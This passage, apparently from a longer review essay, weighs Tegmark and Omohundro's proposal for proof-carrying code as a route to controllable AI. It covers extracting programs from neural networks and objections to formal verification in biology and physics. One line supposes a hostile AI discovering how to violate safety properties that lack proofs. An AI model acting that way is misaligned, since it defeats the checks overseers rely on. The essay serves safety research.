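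No people took part in this study. Kohler and colleagues defend their measurements by noting that earlier studies with people reached similar conclusions. In one of these, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people recruited online worked out the answers of several kinds of program. They did better with decision trees and weighted sums than with neural networks, and they could not manage the largest networks. The 2019 study acknowledges that a small network may still be easier than a very large tree. But measurements of time and bytes don't show whether a reader would recognise what a program is doing, which is the main difference between the two programs that add five numbers.

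### The argument for provably safe programs

Whether people can read the extracted program matters less in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want powerful computers to run only "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. The checker can be very short, and one they cite has 300 lines. People would write the specifications, with help from AI.

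They expect that most of these programs will not be neural networks, because networks seem too messy inside to verify. They think this need not reduce performance. Networks are good at learning because a computer can improve their weights a little at a time, whereas finding a program means searching through an enormous number of candidates. Once a network has found a good method, ordinary code could carry it out just as well. An AI might write the code for what it has learned, as a physicist writes down a law, or a second AI might extract the code from the network, as MIPS does on a small scale.

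Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI. They argue that because computers are finite, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a hostile AI may find out how. But a proof can exist and still be too long for any computer to find or check. For a finite program, it might consist of going through every possible input. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe. The plan works only if useful safety properties have proofs of a manageable length.

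They wrote in 2023 that AI was not yet good enough at proving theorems for this but probably soon would be, and the machine-written proofs of 2026 support that forecast. Extraction is much further behind. The 2023 forum post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, which is optimistic about understanding networks, acknowledged that nobody had worked out what the vast majority of the weights in models like GPT-4 do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the head of one research team described a move towards a "more pragmatic vision", with methods tested on specific safety problems in current models. That is a much more modest aim than extracting a program that can replace the whole network.

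The alternative is for an AI to write down its own knowledge as code. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this may require an AI about as capable as the ones they want to make safe, and that by the time one exists, it could be too late.

### Whether a capable symbolic system would be clearer

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that replacing neural networks with another kind of system would not make models much easier to understand, because most of the difficulty comes from what the networks learn. A model that predicts human writing has to represent nearly everything people write about. On this view, any other kind of system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be about as hard to understand.

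One objection in the replies to the post was that this undermines efforts to interpret networks, which assume that a network's workings can be put in a more abstract form. If so, people could in principle have written that form directly. Another reply was that a form can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, many networks consist of units that either output zero or pass on a weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. A decision tree could therefore copy the network exactly by testing each unit in turn and ending in the right formula. But even a network of 32 units has up to 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, although many of them may never occur. A system that learned trees directly might never find this tree.

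Chess offers some support for writing programs by hand. One commenter pointed out that hand-coded rules for evaluating positions worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them, and thought the rules would have kept improving, only more slowly. Others proposed building networks from separate parts with narrow connections between them, which resembles how Shapiro divided his chess problem.

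The work on MIPS shows that a program can be hard to read even when its task is simple. One of the programs for adding five numbers was convoluted, and MIPS could simplify it without changing what it did. Another commenter made a similar point about large networks, whose internal representations are often confused and overlapping, and the post's author agreed that the post had made interpretation sound too easy. But even a tidy program that contained as much knowledge as a language model would be too long for anyone to read in full.

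*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that symbolic systems look clear largely because of their labels. Its example is a small model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Replacing the words with random strings changes none of the calculations, but a reader can no longer tell what the model is about. Labelling a part of the model "rain" also doesn't guarantee that it tracks rain, just as the label "adjacent" did not make Cigol's two facts cover all neighbouring ranks.

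A reply to that post pointed out that size matters too. A system that needs 5 unlabelled quantities for a problem is plainly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people will understand neither system. The small extracted programs belong to the first case, and a symbolic system with the abilities of a language model would probably belong to the second. Pushing a network towards a simpler form could also make training much less efficient. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, another forum post, estimates that making a network sparse enough to be useful, with most connections set to zero, makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient.

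### Specifying safety in the physical world

A proof about a physical system also needs a mathematical description of its surroundings. Bastani and colleagues could prove that their tree never loses at simplified Pong because they had written down the rules of that game. They had no such description of Atari Pong, so they could not prove the same about the larger tree. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps under simplified physics.

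Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to require a proof of safety before they operate. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that a proposal about biological safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" general AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes.

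An advocate of provable safety, replying to Dickson, agreed with most of his specific points but drew a different conclusion. The advocate argued that the slow adoption of formal methods in the past is a poor guide, because within a decade people will probably face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems will be much better at mathematics. This is a good reason to expect more and longer proofs, but a weaker answer to Dickson's point about missing rules and data, because better mathematics does not provide measurements of what is in a cell.

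Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to bound the errors in a model of a physical device. They also suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as computer security. One example is a proof that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They call this specification quite easy to write, and it would rule out many kinds of break-in, but not those that use a stolen password.
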